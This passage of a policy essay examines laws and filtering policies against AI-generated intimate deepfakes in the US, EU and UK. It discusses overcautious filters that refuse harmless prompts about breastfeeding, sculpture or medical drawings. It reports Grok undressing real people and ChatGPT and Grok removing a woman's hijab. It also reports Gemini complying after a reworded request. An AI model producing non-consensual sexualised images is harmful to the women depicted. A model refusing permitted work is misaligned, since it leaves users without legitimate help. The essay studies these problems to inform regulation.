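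| European Union | May not supply a system meant for such images, or one that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their services |
| United Kingdom | New offence for generators intended for child abuse images, not yet in force in August | Must deal with illegal images or face fines from the regulator, Ofcom |

In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law on May 19, 2025. It criminalizes "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic, according to Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan's *TAKE IT DOWN Act*. The act's requirement to remove such images took effect a year later, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it. The requirement covers websites and apps that host users' content, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate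 Images Online* (2026).

X has this duty because it hosts users' posts, but a company that only supplied a generator would not have it. The duty to remove copies is also narrow. The FTC (2026) describes it as covering "known identical copies", so a victim whose photograph someone edits ten ways may have to report all ten pictures.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban to the AI Act, in effect since December 2, on realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without explicit consent. A second ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company breaks the rules if it supplies a system intended to make such material, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. Fines can reach €35 million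 or 7 percent of worldwide turnover (Faisal, 2026, *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2*).

The European Union's law doesn't prescribe a particular filter. Its recitals, which explain the rules, list cleaning training data, training models to refuse, checking prompts, classifying outputs and detecting abuse as possible safeguards. The safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, and the company has to correct reported misuse.

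The European Commission's original proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council and the Parliament added it to their negotiating positions in March 2026, after the Grok scandal, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban would not cover many of the pictures that caused the scandal, because it excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexually explicit activity, such as a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini.

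The AI Act's ban on use applies only to those who use a system intending to make such material, so it doesn't cover accidental results. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons. National criminal law therefore has to deal with most individual abusers.

A day after the EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible there, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too soon to call the ban a failure. *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms. The Commission is also consulting on guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella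 bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new law. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks of their services. X never mentioned Grok in its three annual risk reports, and in one it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok belonged in these reports because it is either part of X or a related system. The Commission is investigating. If Vergnolle is right, regulators could have acted against X under the older law. But the new ban also covers small nudification sites, which the older law's risk rules do not, because they apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

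Since August, EU rules have also required labels on deepfakes, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Labels help against political fakes, which work by deceiving people, but they do little for the victim of a fake nude, who is humiliated even if the picture is labelled.

**United Kingdom.** The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it can apply before anyone publishes the image. In January 2026, the government said it would bring this offence into force and that it planned to ban nudification apps.

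Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok the same month. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

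The US and EU rules on intimate images don't cover violence without sexual content. A realistic fake image of a real woman, fully dressed but covered in bruises, would fall outside both. Canadian members of parliament considered closing a similar gap in spring 2026. They extended a bill on intimate images to "nearly nude" ones but rejected a proposal to include people covered in blood or bruises.

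### Objections to filtering

**Broad filters block art, journalism and health education**, which is a serious objection to them. Riccio and colleagues found that they can refuse prompts about breastfeeding or a sculpture in a museum. A filter for gore could also stop an illustrator from reconstructing a massacre from survivors' testimony.

That argument is much weaker against a narrow rule about real people. The EU ban does not cover invented people, cartoonish bodies, medical simulations or clothing try-on apps that don't expose intimate parts. A satirist can still publish a crude caricature of a naked politician, but not a realistic fake photograph.

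Companies may block more than the law requires. The EU ban carries large fines for letting a prohibited picture through but no penalty for refusing a harmless one. A cautious company could therefore refuse all nudity, including medical drawings that the law allows.

Women are the main targets of fake nudes, and in several audits filters also blocked harmless pictures of women more often than those of men. The women protected are often not the ones whose pictures are blocked, and a photographer whose portraits of women disappear does not benefit when the filter protects someone else. A company could even out the error rates by raising the threshold for blocking pictures of women, but that would let more sexualised pictures of women through.

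A better classifier could reduce both problems. OpenAI's improved DALL-E 3 classifier raised less than half as many false alarms as the original and caught almost the same share of sexual images. OpenAI didn't report the rates by gender, so the gap between women and men may have remained.

Filters on popular image generators can prevent a lot of casual abuse, even if they don't stop determined abusers. Some users will certainly move to unfiltered models, and anyone who already runs an open-weight model at home can ignore ChatGPT's filters. But many people who misuse a convenient tool probably wouldn't go to the trouble of finding another. Unfiltered models were available throughout 2025, yet the flood of sexualized pictures on X came when Grok made undressing people in photos easy and public.

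It isn't yet clear what the EU ban requires of open-weight developers. Under the recitals, regulators should consider how a company releases its system, including open-source releases, but safeguards must also withstand foreseeable circumvention that needs no "significant technical modification". If regulators consider leaving out Stable Diffusion's safety checker a significant modification, removable filters might be enough, and the ban would have little effect on models that people run at home. Otherwise, a developer would need to build protections into the weights.

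### The hijab test and the power of private companies

Another objection is that a few companies decide what hundreds of millions of people may depict. In October 2026, the Guardian tested how four chatbots handled requests to alter AI-generated portraits. ChatGPT and Grok removed a woman's hijab but refused to remove a woman's dress, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026). Google's Gemini first refused to remove the hijab, but produced a picture without it when testers asked it to make the woman look more "western". Anthropic's Claude has no image tools and said it would not remove a hijab even if it had them.

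The newspaper ran the test after Julien Odoul, a French member of parliament from the National Rally party, posted a photograph of a real Muslim woman that had been altered to show her without her hijab and long dress. It isn't known who made that picture or with what software.

ChatGPT's explanation for the difference was that removing a dress "would expose the person's body", whereas removing a hijab changes a head covering. This reflects a particular view of which parts of a person need protection. A woman who covers her hair for religious reasons may regard a picture of herself without her hijab as a serious violation, even though it contains no nudity. Grok's answers suggest an even narrower view, because it refused to remove the dress but then offered to replace it with underwear.

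The women in the Guardian's test were invented, so the results don't show what the systems would do with a photograph of a real woman. The test also covered only a few requests, and a chatbot's explanation may not match the rule its filter applies. Still, the different treatment of a hijab and a dress fits the companies' focus on nudity. The EU ban has the same focus, and its list of intimate parts includes genitals, buttocks and breasts but not hair.

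A company that declines to filter is still making a moral judgement. xAI made one when it allowed Grok to undress strangers in images, and the consequences fell on women who had never used Grok. But if governments set every rule, they could use a vague ban on offensive pictures to suppress criticism. It makes more sense for legislatures to define the serious harms that no company may permit, and for companies to publish any further restrictions. Users could then object to a specific rule, such as one that treats a head covering as ordinary clothing.

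### Choosing a filtering policy

**Separate rules for real people.** A rule about real people is easiest to apply when a user uploads a photograph. If the user asks to make the person's clothing more revealing, the system can refuse before it generates anything. It doesn't need an NSFW classifier, so it avoids the errors those classifiers make on harmless pictures of women. The rule should cover everyone, since a list of celebrities' names would have missed many of the people targeted with Grok. It should also ban making any clothing more revealing instead of naming specific garments, because Grok went on producing leotards after X's rule named bikinis.

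This rule would also stop people from editing pictures of themselves. A swimwear shop could avoid the problem by checking that customers upload photographs of themselves. Under the EU recitals, systems designed to make intimate images of real people should have reliable proof of consent. Adding the hijab to the rule would be harder, because a woman who wears one may want to see herself with a new hairstyle. Consent would again be the better test, but a general chatbot can't easily check it.

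**Different thresholds.** The right threshold depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that an image is harmful, H the harm done by showing it if it is, and C the cost of blocking it if it isn't. Showing the image has an expected cost of pH, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. Blocking is therefore better when

p > C / (C + H)

If showing a fake nude of a real person is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the system should block any image with more than a 1 percent chance of being one. If showing an unacceptably gory battle scene to an adult is only as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is 50 percent. Showing the scene to a young child is more harmful, so the threshold should be lower.

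People will disagree about these estimates, but if a company publishes them, critics can dispute specific figures. The company also has to check its classifier against human labels, because a score of 0.3 doesn't necessarily mean a 30 percent chance of harm. If thresholds vary with age, the company needs a way to determine users' ages, and strict checks require collecting more personal data.

**Published error rates by gender.** A company could cheaply measure how often its filter wrongly blocks harmless pictures of women and of men. If the rates were 4 percent for women and 2 percent for men, a test with about 1,140 pictures of each would detect the difference four times in five. The company should publish both rates along with the filter's recall. If it published only the gap, it could narrow it by wrongly blocking more pictures of men. The Digital Omnibus lets companies process sensitive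 data, such as information about race or religion, when this is strictly necessary to correct certain biases, but it doesn't require them to look for bias.

If an image generator refuses a health charity's request for a drawing of a breast examination, the charity needs to be told why and to be able to appeal to a human reviewer. A person who finds a fake nude of herself needs it removed quickly and further edits of the same photograph blocked. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving each removal request a number and sending victims updates, and companies could do the same for refused prompts. Appeals can't replace an audit, because many users will reword a refused prompt or give up without complaining.
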